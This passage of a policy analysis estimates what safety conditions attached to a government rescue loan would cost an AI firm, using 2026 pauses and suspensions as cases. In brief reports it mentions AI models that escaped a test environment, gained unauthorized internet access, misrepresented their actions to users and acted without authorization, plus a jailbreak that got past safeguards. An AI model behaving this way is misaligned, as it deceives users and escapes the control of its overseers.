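The drafters can reduce the cost by letting outside testing overlap with the firm's own final checks. If 30 of the 45 days of notice overlap with those checks, the release is 15 days late. At the same daily loss, four such delays a year would cost $800 million instead of $1.6 billion.

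### The pauses, delays and suspensions of 2026

AI developers stopped or delayed work several times in 2026, but the public record says little about what this cost them.

In June, OpenAI delayed the wider launch of GPT-5.6 at the Trump administration's request. Hindustan Times reports the delay but gives no figure for lost sales.

Anthropic had much less warning. At 5:21 pm on June 12, the US government ordered it to stop all foreigners, including its own foreign employees, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer but kept its other models available, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government later lifted the restrictions.

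Fortune (2026) speculated at the time that the order could make investors less enthusiastic about Anthropic's planned share listing. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that such measures could damage its reputation. Its warning of "material revenue losses" refers instead to the president's February order that federal agencies stop using its models and to the Defense Department's decision to label it a security risk, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

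Anthropic's later sales don't show the effect either. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter to $16.96 billion in the third. That is 47 percent growth, down from about 145 percent the quarter before. The suspension might have contributed to the slowdown, but thezvi offers several other explanations, including unpopular Claude models, strong competition from GPT-6 Astra and a seasonal dip in use. The newsletter also mentions problems with Fable's data retention, which are relevant because the incident-reporting condition would require the example firm to keep its agents' logs for years.

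To measure the effect, a researcher would need Fable 5's daily sales before, during and after the suspension, as well as how many customers switched to Anthropic's other models and how many went to a rival.

The suspension also suggests that testing may not protect a company's sales. Before the launch, the US and British governments, private organizations and Anthropic's own teams had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards. Anthropic understood that the government suspended the model over a newly reported jailbreak, a method of getting around those safeguards. It suspects that no developer can yet prevent jailbreaks completely. It also argued that applying the same standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments" (quoted in Pygas, 2026, *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?*).

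A rescue agreement couldn't stop another department from using its export powers, but it could at least make its own delays predictable. Customers can plan around a 45-day notice more easily than around a letter that takes effect immediately.

OpenAI's training pauses were its own decision. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that the company paused frontier training in August, after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, and moved resources to safety. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September, when a research model gained limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports the length of this second pause as 11 days.

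OpenAI used the September pause to have teams of AI agents attack its own defenses. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Neither report gives a commercial cost. A training pause would mostly affect sales later, if it delayed the next model.

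Later in September, OpenAI canceled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. The model had misrepresented its actions to users more often than earlier versions and had acted without authorization. Anthropic launched Sonnet 5.5 the same day, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures*.

According to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, OpenAI gave no new release date but planned to train the same base model further for later versions, so it didn't waste everything it had spent. It could also keep selling GPT-6 Astra. Its loss was the extra revenue the newer model would have earned, which can't be observed.

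Anthropic also delayed the initial training of a new model by more than a month to protect it better against theft. The company warns in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to less careful competitors. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence that the delay harmed Anthropic.

Both companies evidently thought they could bear these delays, though OpenAI was also under pressure from lawsuits and regulators. A rescued firm would be less able to bear them. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, more than four times the example firm's entire loan.

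### Whether the firm would fail again

Lower earnings are especially dangerous for a company with fixed bills. Because Anthropic's customers mostly pay for what they use, slower growth could leave the company short of cash and more likely to default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

Suppose that, without the conditions, the example firm would have $2.5 billion left in its first year after paying its interest and other bills. The delays and direct costs of the conditions reduce that by about $2.1 billion, so the firm survives with about $400 million. If it would otherwise have only $1.5 billion left, it ends the year about $600 million short.

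The government could cover that shortfall by lending about 2 percent more at the start, so the objection is partly an argument for including the cost of the conditions in the loan. But if a firm came up short every year, officials would have to ask whether it was worth rescuing.

The conditions could also prevent a second failure. Suppose an accident with an AI agent would cost the firm $20 billion in lawsuits and lost customers. The conditions would have to lower the yearly chance of that accident by more than ten percentage points to pay for themselves in the firm's own accounts, which is a lot to expect. But if the accident would also cost other people $200 billion, and those losses are counted too, a reduction of about one percentage point would be enough. So the government may be right to require the conditions even if the firm's managers are right that they lose money.

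### The government's interest in fast sales

Suppose that in month 10 the firm's managers ask officials to let them skip a test. They say an early release would lower the firm's chance of default from 20 to 15 percent. If the government would lose half of its $30 billion in a default, the early release would reduce its expected loss by $750 million. This benefit would show up in the lending agency's accounts, but most of the harm from an unsafe model would not.

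If safety conditions slow the firm's recovery, officials who already hesitate to impose ruinous penalties would also have a financial reason to relax the conditions they wrote. For a government that lent the firm money, this reason is strongest when the firm is weak, because faster sales make default less likely. Once default is unlikely, faster sales don't increase the fixed interest the government receives. A government that holds shares, such as the 5 percent that OpenAI reportedly offered, would keep gaining from faster sales after the firm had recovered.

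Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, worries about this incentive. Quartz paraphrases her as saying that a government with a financial stake in OpenAI or Anthropic would have a powerful reason to rescue the company if things went wrong, and to regulate its safety less strictly until then. In her January letter to OpenAI, which was about money, she called loan guarantees "important tools" for critical industries but objected to using them so that taxpayers bear the risk while executives and investors get rich, according to her office's *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests* (2026).

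Indranil Bandyopadhyay, an analyst at Forrester Research, said that a government stake could reassure investors nervous about future regulation, according to Hindustan Times. That reassurance would help a firm recover, but if it came from an expectation of lenient regulation, it would support Warren's argument. Bandyopadhyay also warned that other countries might demand their own stakes before letting AI companies into their markets.

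One reply is that the Treasury could make the loan and collect the interest, while a separate agency with no financial stake enforced the conditions and decided whether the firm had met them. The Treasury would have no power to waive a test.

Congress would probably have to give that agency its powers. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) suggests splitting the handling of AI incident reports between the Commerce Department's export-control bureau and CAISI, but notes that neither currently has a mandate to enforce such reporting. A separate agency would also answer to the same president as the Treasury. It could resist an official who wanted to protect a loan, but probably not a president who wanted the company to succeed. Enforcement by states and an independent trust would offer more protection against pressure from a president.

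The enforcement agency might also be too strict, because few people would blame it if the firm failed again. The Treasury should therefore be able to publish an estimate of what a decision would cost the firm, and the agency should have to respond in writing. The agency would still make the decision.

### Competitors without conditions

If a rival releases a similar model on the day the example firm starts its 45-day notice, the rival can sign up customers while the firm waits. Open models, which anyone can download, trail closed ones by only about four months, according to Epoch AI research cited by Yeni Şafak. A 45-day delay would use up more than a third of that lead. Prices are also falling, so a delayed model may sell for less. Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20 percent in September, after OpenAI made a fivefold cut in July.

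However, customers don't always choose the cheapest model. Open models handled more than half of the text traffic on the developer platform Vercel in August, but Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money spent there. Some customers who pay extra for a model they prefer would probably wait a few weeks for its successor.

The rescued firm also saves $900 million a year in interest on its government loan, an advantage its rivals lack. This saving covers about two-fifths of the $2.1 billion cost of the conditions. It ends when the firm refinances in month 24, but the conditions continue until month 60. The firm's competitive disadvantage is therefore likely to be largest in those last three years, after the public has stopped thinking of it as a rescued company.

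Industry-wide rules would address this most directly. If every American developer had to wait 45 days, none could win customers by skipping the tests, though foreign and open models might still gain. Anthropic will slow its development only if the rest of the industry does too, according to thezvi. But Congress would have to pass such rules, and the firm might need rescuing before then. The rescue agreement could let one set of tests satisfy both the contract and any later law, so the firm wouldn't be delayed twice.

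Alternatively, the conditions could tighten as the firm's revenue recovers. The firm might reserve 2 percent of its compute for safety research at first and 5 percent once its yearly revenue passed $25 billion. On a $10 billion compute bill, this would free $300 million a year when cash was shortest, compared with reserving 5 percent from the start. But it would delay research that, based on Gan's model, should probably be done early. The original agreement would also have to specify the later increase.

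Revenue would be a poor basis for the testing and security conditions, because a struggling firm's model can be as dangerous as a rich one's. Mehta would tighten safeguards according to what a developer's internal models can do and affect. One of the proposed measures is

effective compute at risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

The score multiplies a model's training compute by its autonomy and its reach, each rated from 0 to 1. A model with 100 units of training compute, an autonomy of 0.8 and a reach of 0.25 scores 20. If the firm doubles the model's reach by connecting it to more systems, the score rises to 40 and the firm needs stronger safeguards, even if its revenue hasn't changed. Mehta's proposal would also tighten the rules immediately if a model crossed a danger threshold. The score is only an estimate, and someone would have to decide what counts as half the maximum reach.

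Extra public money could pay for compliance without weakening any condition. The direct costs of $524 million a year come to $2.6 billion over five years, or about 9 percent of the loan. The government should pay the testers and the monitor directly, because the firm could spend a cash grant on something else.

Compensating the firm for delayed sales would cost another $8 billion at the assumed rate. The firm would also have an incentive to exaggerate its losses, and officials would have no actual sales to check its claims against. Opponents of bailouts would call any such payment a second subsidy, with some justification, but paying for tests would at least give the public the test results.
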